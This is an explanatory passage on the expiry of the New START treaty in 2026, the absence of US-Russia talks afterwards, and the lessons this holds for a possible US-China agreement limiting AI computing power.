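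When New START expired on 5 February 2026, no agreement limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. On 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

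Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while they worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of agreement that included China. In Shenzhen the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association says their countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. No negotiations on limits were under way by December.

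Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to an agreement before anyone works out how to enforce it. Verification was not the main obstacle to replacing New START, since the United States and Russia knew how to count missiles and warheads. Similarly, better sensors in data centres would not, by themselves, persuade Trump or Xi to accept a cap on AI.

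The United States and China could begin limiting AI without other countries, because together they have received about four-fifths of new AI computing power. That is an advantage over nuclear arms control, where Washington no longer wanted a treaty that excluded China. But the two countries would have far less experience to draw on. American and Russian negotiators completed New START in about a year, largely because they had learned from earlier treaties what to count, what to show each other and what to keep covered.
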